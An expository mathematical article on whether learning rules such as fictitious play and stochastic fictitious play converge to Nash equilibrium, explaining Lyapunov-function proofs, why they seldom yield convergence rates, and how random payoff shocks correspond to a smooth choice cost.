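# Lyapunov proofs that learning converges to Nash equilibrium, and why they rarely give convergence rates

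## Learning in repeated games and the equations that describe it

The theory of learning in games studies players who face the same game repeatedly and adjust their choices to what the others have done. Its central question is whether this adjustment leads to Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The traditional argument for expecting equilibrium relies on strong assumptions, that players are rational and already know what the others will do. Players without special insight might still reach equilibrium by learning from experience. In some kinds of game they do, but in others play cycles forever.

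Most proofs of convergence replace the random, round-by-round process with a differential equation and show that its solutions converge to equilibrium. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in one direction along every solution. These proofs work well for establishing where learning ends up, but they rarely show how many rounds that takes.

### Games, mixed strategies and the Nash gap

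A finite game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins one unit from the other player if the coins agree and loses one unit if they differ.

Neither player wants to be predictable in this game, so we allow players to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a mixed strategy profile, written x, lists one for each player. A best response is any strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given the others' strategies. A profile is a Nash equilibrium when every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Matching pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players show heads with probability 1/2.

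To speak of getting closer to equilibrium one needs a measure of distance from it. The Nash gap adds up, over all players, what each could gain by switching to a best response:

G(x) = Σᵢ [ maxₐ uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ]

Here uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, a ranges over player i's actions, and x₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. No term can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when no player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

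Suppose that in matching pennies the matcher shows heads with probability 0.6 and the opponent with probability 0.7. The matcher's expected payoff is then 0.08. Always showing heads would raise it to 0.40, a gain of 0.32. The opponent expects −0.08 and could get 0.20 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.28. The Nash gap is the sum of the two gains, 0.60.

### Fictitious play

George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria, and economists later adopted it as a model of learning. In every round, each player best-responds to the average of the opponents' past actions. A player who has seen heads in 30 of 50 rounds acts as if the opponent will show heads with probability 0.6.

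In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) trace the process in a small game. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5, 1 | 8, 4.7 | 2, 3 |
| Row 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |

Each player starts with weights on the opponent's actions, as if they had already played a few rounds. The row player's weights are 1, 0 and 4.32 on the three columns, and the column player's are 3 and 5.7 on the two rows. Given these beliefs, the row player expects a payoff of 3.62 from row 2 and 2.56 from row 1, while the column player expects slightly more from column 3 than from the other two columns. They therefore play row 2 and column 3. The row player then adds 1 to the weight on column 3, the column player adds 1 to the weight on row 2, and both recompute their expected payoffs.

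By round eight the players reach row 1 and column 2. Each choice is the only best response to the other, so every repetition strengthens the beliefs that led to it, and the players never switch.

If we lower only the column player's payoff of 4.7 to 4 and keep the same starting weights, the column player never picks column 2, and play cycles through the other four cells in longer and longer runs. The averages still converge, with the row player choosing row 1 in one third of the rounds and the column player choosing column 1 in two fifths of them and column 3 in the rest. These frequencies form a mixed Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps show that whenever the averages converge in a two-player game, they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

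Players in this model are myopic, so they maximise the current payoff and ignore how today's action affects the opponent's beliefs tomorrow, though a patient player could exploit that effect. Fudenberg and Kreps call repeated meetings of the same myopic players "a fairly unsavory combination". They find myopia easier to defend when members of a large population meet at random, because each player's choice then has little influence on future opponents.

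### Why payoffs receive random shocks

The averages can converge even when play in each round does not. Under plain fictitious play, a player almost always has a single best response and plays it with certainty, so beliefs may approach a mixed equilibrium while the players themselves keep switching between pure actions.

Fudenberg and Kreps give a clear example of the mismatch. Two players each choose action 1 or action 2. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. If they differ, the one who chose action 1 gets 2 and the other gets 1. Both players start with identical beliefs, chosen so that the two actions never tie as best responses. By symmetry they make the same choice in every round, so they always earn zero. Yet the fraction of rounds in which each chooses action 1 approaches two thirds, the mixed equilibrium probability, so the Nash gap of the averages goes to zero. At that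 equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 2/3 per round.

The example depends on its symmetry, and Fudenberg and Kreps concede that in games where each player has two actions, the correlation disappears for almost all payoffs. Their main objection is that the players have not learned to play a mixed strategy, whatever happens to their beliefs, and this objection does not depend on the symmetry.

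Their remedy comes from John Harsanyi, who in 1973 reinterpreted mixed strategies as the result of small private influences on payoffs. In stochastic fictitious play, each player's payoffs receive fresh random shocks every round. The player sees the shocks, adds them to the payoffs expected from past play, and picks the action with the highest total. The player strictly prefers that action, but opponents cannot see the shocks, so to them the choice is random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the player's beliefs.

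For one convenient distribution of the shocks, the extreme value distribution, these probabilities follow the logit (or softmax) rule:

probability of action a = exp(u(a)/η) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/η)

The noise level η sets the size of the shocks. Suppose a matcher believes that the opponent shows heads 55 per cent of the time, so that heads has an expected payoff of 0.1 and tails −0.1. Under plain fictitious play the matcher always shows heads. With η = 0.1 the probability of heads is 0.88, and with η = 1 it is 0.55. The choice approaches an exact best response as η goes to zero and a fair coin toss as η grows. Fudenberg and Kreps proved that in games with two players, two actions each and a single mixed equilibrium, learning with such shocks converges with probability one, and this time intended behaviour converges along with beliefs.

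### From averages to a differential equation

Let Z(t) be the profile of average play after t rounds. Let a(t+1) be the actions in the next round, each written as a distribution with weight one on the chosen action. The new total is the old total plus the latest action:

(t+1) Z(t+1) = t Z(t) + a(t+1)

Subtract (t+1) Z(t) from both sides and divide by t+1:

Z(t+1) − Z(t) = (1/(t+1)) · (a(t+1) − Z(t))

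The average moves 1/(t+1) of the way towards the latest action, so it moves a tenth of the way in the tenth round and a thousandth of the way in the thousandth.

In stochastic fictitious play the action a(t+1) is random. If the current average is z, its expected value is the smoothed best response to z, which can be written BRη(z). The expected movement is therefore

E[ Z(t+1) − Z(t) | Z(t) = z ] = (1/(t+1)) · (BRη(z) − z)

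The next step is to treat 1/(t+1) as the length of a short interval of time. Expected movement divided by elapsed time is a velocity, and as the intervals shrink the process looks more and more like a solution of

dx/ds = BRη(x) − x

This is the mean dynamic of stochastic fictitious play, called the perturbed best response dynamic. Without shocks, the same steps give the best response dynamic, dx/ds ∈ BR(x) − x, in which average play moves straight toward a current best response. The symbol ∈ replaces the equals sign because there are several best responses at a tie, and the path may then continue in more than one way. The perturbed version has a smooth, single-valued right-hand side, so exactly one solution leaves each starting point.

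The rest points of the perturbed dynamic are the points where BRη(x) = x. They are generally not Nash equilibria of the original game, because the shocks slightly distort choices. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) prove in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that if the shocks shrink to zero and the corresponding rest points converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with logit choice, the rest point is the Nash equilibrium at every noise level, and each player chooses each action with probability one half.

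The equation also arises outside fictitious play. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, derive it from four models, including one in which members of a large population revise their strategies at random times and another in which each member has fixed private tastes.

### Rescaled time

The variable s in these equations is roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds, t. Each round adds 1/(t+1) to s, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t grows like ln t, up to a constant, so we can set s = ln t, or t = e^s. A value of s = 5 corresponds to about 150 rounds, s = 10 to about 22,000, and s = 20 to about 485 million.

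Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, writes continuous fictitious play in ordinary time as dx/dt ∈ (BR(x) − x)/t. It traces the same paths as the best response dynamic, but at an ever slower pace, because a player with a thousand observations hardly changes their beliefs after one more.

This change of clock matters whenever somebody quotes a speed. While the best response stays fixed at some b, the best response dynamic has the solution

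x(s) = b + e^(−s) (x(0) − b)

so the distance to b shrinks exponentially in s. In rounds, e^(−s) is 1/t, and to halve the distance the players must double the number of rounds they have already played. A decay of e^(−s/2) is a decay of 1/√t. "Exponential convergence" of the differential equation is thus a power of t for fictitious play.

The population models use a different time scale. *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) studies one in which each person reconsiders their strategy at a constant average rate and responds to what the population is doing now, not to an average over the whole past. Time in the differential equation is therefore ordinary time, and an exponential decay remains exponential.

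### Games in which play cycles

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley disproved the conjecture that the averages in fictitious play always converge to equilibrium. In his counterexample, two players each choose 1, 2, or 3. The row player gets 1 for choosing the same number as the column player and 0 otherwise. The column player gets 1 for choosing 3 against 1, 1 against 2, or 2 against 3, and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

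Suppose play starts at (1,1). The row player has no reason to switch, but the column player eventually moves to 3, and the row player then follows. Play continues to cycle through the six pairs (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1) and back to (1,1). The runs get longer because a player who has built up a long record in favour of one action needs an even longer record to abandon it. Shapley calculated that in the limit each run is about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so a full circuit multiplies the lengths by about 9.9. Each new run therefore makes up a fixed share of the whole history, and the averages do not converge. They approach a six-sided loop that stays away from the equilibrium, with a Nash gap between 0.27 and 0.29.

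Actions can cycle without causing this failure. In matching pennies the players repeat a four-step cycle, from heads-heads to heads-tails to tails-tails to tails-heads, yet their averages spiral in to one half. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström showed in 1998 that in a two-player game whose equilibrium uses every action, the averages cannot converge if continuous fictitious play repeats a cycle of more than four steps.

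James Jordan's 1993 example has three players with only two actions each, heads and tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. In the unique equilibrium, each player plays heads with probability one half, but fictitious play again settles into a six-step cycle.

Shocks to payoffs do not always make fictitious play converge. In *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) prove that stochastic fictitious play in Jordan's game has probability zero of converging to the equilibrium when the shocks are small, and converges to it with probability one when they are spread widely enough. With payoffs of +1 and −1 and logit choice, the equilibrium loses its local stability once η falls below 1/2. Shocks can therefore stop the cycling in this game, but only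 when they are large enough to outweigh much of the players' payoffs.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give reason to think that such games are not rare. They draw a graph with one node for every combination of pure actions and an arrow from one node to another wherever a single player would gain by making that switch. If the graph contains a cycle with no arrow leading out, as in Shapley's and Jordan's games, the cycle is stable under the best response dynamic, so paths that start near it stay near it, whatever the exact sizes of the payoffs. Learning can also fail when players share an interest in coordinating. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, construct coordination games in which fictitious play does not converge.

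### Four classes of games and a common programme

A convergence theorem must therefore assume something about the payoffs. Four classes of games have proved tractable:

- In a zero-sum game, two players have exactly opposed interests, so that whatever one wins the other loses.
- A game with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy is a symmetric two-player game with a mixed strategy that uses every action and earns more against any nearby mixture than that mixture earns against itself.
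- In a potential game, a single function shared by all players records what each of them gains or loses by switching, as if they all had the same payoff.
- In a supermodular game, each player's actions have an order from low to high, and a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others.

The list is not exhaustive. For example, Berger proves that continuous fictitious play converges in every two-player game where one player has only two actions, apart from degenerate cases with tied payoffs.

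For plain fictitious play, earlier work had proved that beliefs converge in zero-sum games, games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, potential games and some supermodular games. With shocks, almost nothing was known beyond games with two actions per player. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) set out to close that gap for all four classes by studying the mean dynamic. They first show that, under mild smoothness conditions on the distribution of the shocks, players choose as if there were no shocks but their payoffs were reduced by a smooth function of their mixed strategy. This lets them write down Lyapunov functions for the perturbed best response dynamic in the first three classes. For supermodular games they use the ordering of the actions instead. If one path of the dynamic starts above another, it stays above it, which severely limits where paths can go. They then use limit theorems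 from probability theory to extend the conclusions about the differential equation to the random process that the players generate.

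## How a Lyapunov function proves convergence, and when it gives a rate

We can rarely write down a solution to the perturbed best response dynamic. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, which dates from 1892, does not require one. It follows a single number, the Lyapunov function L(x), instead of the state x, which may have dozens of coordinates. L is continuous and never increases as the state moves. It is strict if it stays constant only along solutions that do not move. Hofbauer and Sandholm use increasing functions, which differ only in sign from the decreasing ones used here.

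A strict Lyapunov function can stop decreasing for an instant. Haraux and Jendoubi (2015), in *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems*, give the example of a robot arm that moves against friction. The arm's energy falls at a rate proportional to the square of its speed, so the energy stops falling when the arm pauses to swing back, and falls again once the arm moves.

### The argument in four steps

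1. The set of mixed strategy profiles is closed and bounded, hence compact, so the continuous function L has a minimum on it. Along a solution x(s), L never increases and cannot fall below that minimum. It therefore approaches some value c.
2. Compactness also guarantees that the path has limit points, which are states y that it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. Because L is continuous, L(y) = c at every one of them.
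3. Start a new solution at a limit point y. Whenever the original path passes very close to y, the two run side by side for a while, so every state on the new solution is also a limit point of the original path. L therefore equals c all along the new solution.
4. Since L is strict, a solution along which it is constant does not move. Hence y is a rest point.

The first three steps make up Joseph LaSalle's invariance principle, which drew on work by the Soviet mathematicians Barbashin and Krasovskii. The four steps imply that the distance from x(s) to the set of rest points goes to zero. If the path kept returning to states at least some fixed distance from that set, compactness would give it a limit point there, which step 4 rules out.

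Step 3 assumes that solutions with nearby starting points stay close for a while. This holds for the smooth perturbed dynamic, but proofs for the best response dynamic need an extra argument because its solutions can branch.

### What the argument leaves open

The four steps do not identify which rest point the path approaches. If there is only one, the path must converge to it. A coordination game with small payoff shocks has several, and the starting point determines which one the players approach.

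The steps also do not guarantee that the path settles at a single point. The limit points of one path form a connected set, so if the rest points with L = c are isolated, the path converges to one of them. If they form a curve, the path may drift along it forever.

Haraux and Jendoubi give an explicit example in the plane. Their function L is positive inside the unit circle and zero on and outside it, and the state always moves in the direction in which L falls most steeply. One solution, in polar coordinates, satisfies

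θ = 1/(1 − r²)

As the radius r approaches 1, the angle θ grows without limit, so the path winds round the circle infinitely often and every point of the circle is a limit point. Near the circle, dθ/ds is close to e^(−θ), so θ grows like ln s and each circuit takes about 535 times as long as the one before. L falls to zero like 1/s.

The four steps also don't estimate how long convergence takes. Step 1 uses the fact that a decreasing quantity with a lower bound must converge, however slowly it decreases. For learning in repeated games, the proof has another gap, because random choices can push play past a rest point. Closing this gap requires examining the chain recurrent set.

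### One Lyapunov function, three speeds

For a single number x between −1 and 1, L(x) = x² is a strict Lyapunov function for each of three equations whose only rest point is x = 0. The four steps therefore prove that x converges to zero in all three.

The first equation is dx/ds = −x, with solution x(s) = x(0) e^(−s).

The second is dx/ds = −x³. By the chain rule, 1/x² has derivative −2x⁻³ · dx/ds = 2, so it grows at a constant rate:

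1/x(s)² = 2s + 1/x(0)², and so x(s) = 1/√(2s + 1/x(0)²)

For large s this is about 1/√(2s).

The third is dx/ds = −x³ e^(−1/x²). Write y = 1/x². The same calculation gives dy/ds = 2e^(−y), or e^y dy = 2 ds, and integrating gives e^y = 2s + c with c = e^(1/x(0)²). Hence

x(s) = 1/√(ln(2s + c))

The table compares the three from x(0) = 1. The last column converts s into rounds of fictitious play through t = e^s.

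| Equation | dL/ds | s needed to reach x = 0.1 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/ds = −x | −2L | 2.3 | 10 |
| dx/ds = −x³ | −2L² | 49.5 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| dx/ds = −x³ e^(−1/x²) | −2L² e^(−1/L) | 1.3 × 10⁴³ | a number with about 6 × 10⁴² digits |

The same thing can happen with any equation dx/ds = F(x). If we multiply the right-hand side by a positive function h(x), the solutions follow the same curves and L is still a strict Lyapunov function, but choosing h small near the rest point can make the approach as slow as we like.

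Lyapunov functions in game theory can likewise give no information about speed. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, point out that the potential of a potential game rises under every dynamic whose direction of motion makes an acute angle with the vector of payoffs. This condition restricts the direction of motion but not its speed. Zero-sum games and games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy have no single function that works for all such dynamics, so each dynamic needs its own. Standard learning rules can also be extremely slow. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) concerns a well-known family of rules that can take exponentially or even doubly exponentially long to converge in games that have a potential.

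The conversion to rounds applies to the differential equation, but actual play moves in discrete steps, which add error. According to *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), continuous fictitious play in a zero-sum game keeps the Nash gap of the running totals constant, so the gap of the averages falls like 1/t. In discrete play, each step overshoots slightly and the gap of the totals grows, so the gap of the averages need not fall as fast as 1/t.

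### Inequalities that give a rate

To obtain a rate we need to know how fast L falls compared with its present size. The simplest such decay inequality is

dL/ds ≤ −cL

for some constant c > 0. It implies that e^(cs) L has a derivative of at most zero, so L(s) ≤ L(0) e^(−cs). In rounds this is L(0) t^(−c).

The constant c becomes the exponent of t, so halving the bound takes twice as many rounds when c = 1 but 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many when c = 0.01.

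A weaker inequality has a power p > 1 on the right:

dL/ds ≤ −cL^p

Now L^(1−p) grows at a rate of at least (p − 1)c, and integrating gives

L(s) ≤ [L(0)^(1−p) + (p − 1)cs]^(−1/(p−1))

This falls like s^(−1/(p−1)), or (ln t)^(−1/(p−1)) in rounds. The second toy equation has p = 2, so x² falls like 1/s and x falls like 1/√s. The third satisfies no inequality of this kind, because e^(−1/L) is smaller than any power of L once L is small enough.

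If p lies between 0 and 1, L reaches zero in finite time. With p = 1/2, √L falls at a rate of at least c/2, so it reaches zero by s = 2√L(0)/c. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, find this square-root behaviour in the best response dynamic near typical mixed equilibria of potential games. A path that converges to such an equilibrium therefore arrives in finite time. It can then stay there for any length of time before leaving, so no single rate can hold from every starting point. They describe rate estimates for learning dynamics as "relatively scarce".

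A function that satisfies a decay inequality can be much harder to find than an ordinary Lyapunov function. Haraux and Jendoubi consider two coupled oscillators, only one of which has friction. The total energy has zero derivative whenever that oscillator is momentarily at rest, so it cannot satisfy dL/ds ≤ −cL. LaSalle's principle still proves that both oscillators come to rest, and because the equations are linear, the convergence is exponential. A direct proof requires adding products of the positions and velocities to the energy, with small, carefully chosen coefficients. Haraux and Jendoubi remark that it would have been very difficult to imagine such a function without already knowing that the system is stable.

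Even an exponential rate is useful only if L measures something we care about. Grüne, Sontag and Wirth, in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, show that when all solutions converge to one stable rest point, a suitable Lyapunov function can always be rescaled into a new function W with dW/ds ≤ −W. In the third toy equation we can take

W(x) = exp(−½ e^(1/x²))

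This W falls exactly like e^(−s), but x converges as slowly as before, because the rescaling changed only how W relates to x. When L is the Nash gap, as it can be in zero-sum games, a decay inequality directly bounds how much the players could still gain by switching strategies.

### The smallest value so far

Often L falls at the rate of some other quantity g:

dL/ds ≤ −g(x), with g(x) ≥ 0

In potential games, for example, L is minus the potential and g is the Nash gap. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest values of L on the state space. Integrating from 0 to s gives

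∫₀ˢ g(x(σ)) dσ ≤ L(x(0)) − L(x(s)) ≤ R

The average of g over this period is at most R/s, so g was at most R/s at some time up to s.

After t rounds, the bound is R/ln t. With R = 1, it guarantees that g has been 0.1 or lower at least once by about round 22,000, but guaranteeing 0.01 takes e¹⁰⁰ rounds, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

The bound holds for the lowest value g has reached so far, and g may have risen since. Haraux and Jendoubi prove that if the integral of g over all time is finite and g is uniformly continuous in time, then g tends to zero, but their lemma gives no rate.

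A small g also does not necessarily mean the state is close to a rest point. In the third toy equation, g = 2x⁴ e^(−1/x²), which is only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ at x = 0.3.

### Łojasiewicz inequalities

There is a general theorem that supplies decay inequalities, due to the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz. It applies to real-analytic functions, which are those that equal their own Taylor series near every point. Let f be such a function and a a point where its gradient ∇f vanishes. Then there are a constant C > 0 and an exponent α, at least 1/2 and less than 1, such that near a

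‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C |f(x) − f(a)|^α

Suppose that the state follows the steepest descent of f, so that dx/ds = −∇f(x), and that it converges to a. Then f falls at the rate ‖∇f‖². Setting L = f − f(a), we get

dL/ds ≤ −C² L^(2α)

This is a decay inequality with p = 2α. If α = 1/2, the decay is exponential. If α is larger, *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows* (2026) gives rates of s^(−1/(2α−1)) for L and s^(−(1−α)/(2α−1)) for the distance to the limit.

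The second toy equation is the steepest descent of f = x⁴/4. Its gradient is x³ = (4f)^(3/4), so α = 3/4, and the formula gives the distance as s^(−1/2), which agrees with the exact solution. The distance can shrink much more slowly than L. With α = 0.99, L falls slightly faster than 1/s, but s must grow by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁹ to halve the bound on the distance. The third toy equation is also a steepest descent, but its f is not analytic at zero and no α below 1 works.

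The inequality also rules out paths that wind forever without converging. Along the path, L^(1−α) falls at a rate of at least (1 − α)C times the speed ‖dx/ds‖. Since L^(1−α) can fall by only a finite amount, the path has finite length and converges to a single point. This conclusion fails for Haraux and Jendoubi's spiral because its function, although infinitely differentiable, is not analytic.

Learning dynamics seldom follow the steepest descent of their Lyapunov functions. *On strict convergence of stochastic gradients* (2016) notes that convergence to a point still holds under an angle condition, which requires the angle between the direction of motion and the direction of steepest descent to stay below 90 degrees by a fixed amount. To get a rate, Haraux and Jendoubi also require a lower bound on the speed of motion in terms of L, which excludes equations slowed down by a tiny factor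 h(x).

In practice, the difficulty is finding the exponent α. The theorem guarantees that α exists without giving its value, and *Łojasiewicz inequalities with explicit exponent for smallest singular value functions* (2016) describes even bounding it as "quite delicate" in general. Explicit bounds exist for polynomials, but they get worse quickly as variables are added. *Improved effective Łojasiewicz inequality and applications* (2022) cites one for a related inequality, which bounds the distance to the solutions of a convex polynomial inequality of degree d in n variables. Its exponent can be as large as (d − 1)ⁿ + 1. A two-player game with three actions each has four free probabilities, and for degree four in four variables this exponent is 82.

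Knowing α would not determine the rate either, because the rate also depends on C, which can be tiny. Haraux and Jendoubi point out that f = εx² has the best possible exponent, 1/2, for every ε > 0, but its constant C = 2√ε shrinks to zero with ε. Under steepest descent this f falls like e^(−4εs), or t^(−4ε) in rounds. Moreover, the inequality holds only near the rest point, and the theorem does not bound the time a path needs to get that close.

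## Replacing random payoff shocks by a smooth cost

To apply the four steps to stochastic fictitious play, we need a Lyapunov function for dx/ds = BRη(x) − x. This is difficult because, for most shock distributions, the choice probabilities in the smoothed best response BRη are integrals with no simple formula. In 2002, Hofbauer and Sandholm avoided this problem by replacing the shocks with a smooth cost. Their theorem concerns one person choosing among several actions, with no game involved.

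### Two models of one choice

Suppose that a person has n actions with payoffs π = (π₁, ..., πₙ). In the random model, each payoff receives a shock ε, and the person takes the action with the highest total. The probability of action a is

C_a(π) = P(π_a + ε_a ≥ π_b + ε_b for every action b)

In the cost model there are no shocks. The person picks a probability distribution y over the actions, earns the expected payoff y·π = Σ y_a π_a, and pays a cost V(y). The person therefore maximises

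y·π − V(y)

Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, suggest reading V as the effort of carrying out a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, for example, (1/2, 1/2) is probably easier to play than (1/999, 998/999).

The theorem assumes that the shocks have a joint density that is positive everywhere and that C is continuously differentiable. Then there is a cost V for which the two models give the same probabilities at every π. This V is strictly convex, and its slope becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, so the person chooses every action with positive probability.

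The shocks to different actions may be correlated and may follow different distributions. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) applies the theorem to softmax choice with a second source of noise in the payoffs. *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems* (Lee, Ito and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work that also covers shocks whose density is zero in places.

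### Why every random shock has a matching cost

Raise the payoff of action b slightly. Action a loses probability to b only in cases where the two were almost tied for the highest total. The rate of loss is therefore the probability density of such ties, which we can call d_ab:

∂C_a/∂π_b = −d_ab

A tie between a and b is also a tie between b and a, so d_ab = d_ba and the matrix of derivatives DC is symmetric.

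The probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever an action gains when its own payoff rises, the others lose. Hence ∂C_a/∂π_a is the sum of d_ab over the other actions b, and for any vector z

z·DC z = Σ_{a<b} d_ab (z_a − z_b)²

This is positive unless all the entries of z are equal. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes no choice.

A function with a symmetric derivative matrix is the gradient of another function, so C = ∇W for some W, and the positive sum above makes W convex. If the shocks have a finite mean, we can take W to be the expected total payoff of the best action:

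W(π) = E[ max_a (π_a + ε_a) ]

A small rise in π_a raises this maximum by the same amount if the person was going to choose a, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. So the slope of W in π_a is the probability of choosing a. Economists call this the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem, and *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) gives a modern statement.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's own contribution starts here. They define V as the Legendre transform of W, a standard way to turn a convex function of payoffs into a convex function of probabilities:

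V(y) = max_π [ y·π − W(π) ]

At the maximum the derivative in π is zero, so y = ∇W(π) = C(π), which means the maximising payoffs are the ones that would lead the person to choose y. By a theorem of convex analysis, such payoffs exist for every y with no zero entries and are unique up to adding a constant to all of them. They are also the gradient of V at y, so ∇V is the inverse of C.

In the cost model, the person maximises y·π − V(y) by setting ∇V(y) equal to π, up to a constant, which holds exactly when y = C(π). This maximum is unique because V is strictly convex.

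The cost V(y) is minus the average shock to the chosen action, because W is the expected payoff y·π plus that average shock. If the shocks have mean zero, a person who always takes the same action gains nothing from them on average, while a person who switches with the shocks tends to get the favourable ones. The cost model represents this lost benefit as the cost of concentrating on one action. Multiplying all shocks by η multiplies V by η.

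### The softmax case

The extreme value shocks behind softmax choice have mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1.28η. Here both functions have simple formulas:

W(π) = η ln Σ_a exp(π_a/η)

V(y) = η Σ_a y_a ln y_a

Differentiating W gives the softmax probabilities y_a, which satisfy η ln y_a = π_a − W(π). Multiplying by y_a and summing over a gives η Σ_a y_a ln y_a = y·π − W(π), which is V(y).

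The table shows what the person in the cost model gets from several choices of y when the two actions have payoffs 1 and 0 and η = 0.5.

| Probability of the better action | Expected payoff | −V(y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.3466 | 0.8466 |
| 0.8000 | 0.8000 | 0.2502 | 1.0502 |
| 0.8808 | 0.8808 | 0.1827 | 1.0635 |
| 0.9500 | 0.9500 | 0.0993 | 1.0493 |
| 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0 | 1.0000 |

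The best choice is 0.8808, which is also the softmax probability e²/(e² + 1). The best total, 1.0635, equals W. With η = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.99995, so the person takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also explain why softmax is so common in this literature. Many simple models of noisy choice make the probability of an action proportional to some increasing function of its payoff. Among these, only softmax can be derived from random payoff shocks or from a smooth cost.

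### A direction in which net payoff always rises

Consider one player in stochastic fictitious play. Let x be this player's average play, U the payoffs of the player's actions against the others' average play, and B = C(U) the smoothed best response. The player's average moves with velocity B − x. If the others stood still, the net payoff x·U − V(x) would change at the rate (U − ∇V(x))·(B − x), and the key lemma states that

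(U − ∇V(x))·(B − x) ≥ 0, with equality only if x = B

Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, proved this for symmetric games in two lines, using only the strict convexity of V. A slightly longer calculation also gives the size of the left-hand side. It uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far V at a point p lies above the tangent to V at another point q:

D(p, q) = V(p) − V(q) − ∇V(q)·(p − q)

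For a strictly convex V this is positive unless p = q. Since B is the choice at payoffs U, we know that U = ∇V(B) up to a constant. The constant has no effect, because the entries of B − x add up to zero. Therefore

(U − ∇V(x))·(B − x) = (∇V(B) − ∇V(x))·(B − x) = D(B, x) + D(x, B)

The second equality follows from writing out the two divergences, because the terms V(B) and V(x) cancel.

In the example with payoffs 1 and 0 and η = 0.5, the left-hand side at x = (1/2, 1/2) is 0.3808, and the two divergences are D(B, x) = 0.1639 and D(x, B) = 0.2169.

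The second of these numbers also appears in the table, as the difference between the best total, 1.0635, and the total at probability one half, 0.8466. This is true in general:

D(x, B) = max_y [ y·U − V(y) ] − [ x·U − V(x) ]

So D(x, B) is what the player could gain by switching, counting the cost. The sum of these gains over all players is the regularised gap, which is the Nash gap of a modified game where the cost is subtracted from each player's payoff. This gap is zero exactly at the rest points of the perturbed best response dynamic, which are therefore the Nash equilibria of the modified game.

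A convergence proof needs only the sign in the lemma, but a rate is easier to prove because the left-hand side is also at least the player's share of the regularised gap. These facts don't determine what happens in a game, because the other players' strategies also change, and U changes with them. Zero-sum games, games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy and potential games each have a structure that controls this effect. Their Lyapunov functions combine the payoffs with V and, in the first two classes, W.

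### How far rest points are from Nash equilibrium

A rest point solves the modified game, so we still need to know how much a player could gain there in the original one. With softmax choice the answer is at most η ln n, where n is the player's number of actions. At a rest point x maximises y·U − η Σ y_b ln y_b. Always playing a single action a earns U_a and costs nothing, since 1·ln 1 = 0, so

U_a ≤ x·U − η Σ_b x_b ln x_b

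The entropy of x, −Σ x_b ln x_b, is at most ln n, its value when all actions are equally likely. So U_a − x·U ≤ η ln n for every action a.

The Nash gap at a rest point, summed over the players, is at most η times the sum of ln n, where n is a player's number of actions. In a two-player game with three actions each, the sum of ln n is 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2, so η = 0.0045 guarantees a gap below 0.01.

The bound is cautious. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, give the exact gain, which is

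η (max_b ln x_b − Σ_b x_b ln x_b)

The gain is zero when all actions are equally likely, which is where the entropy is largest. With payoffs 1 and 0 and η = 0.5, the gain is 0.119, while η ln 2 is 0.347. Maximising the formula over x shows that the gain is at most about 0.28η with two actions and 1.10η with ten.

Away from rest points the same comparison gives a bound with two parts:

Nash gap ≤ regularised gap + η Σᵢ ln nᵢ

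Learning can shrink the first part, but the second remains as long as the shocks stay the same size. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) has a similar result, in which a multiple of the gradient of the regularised payoffs replaces the first part.

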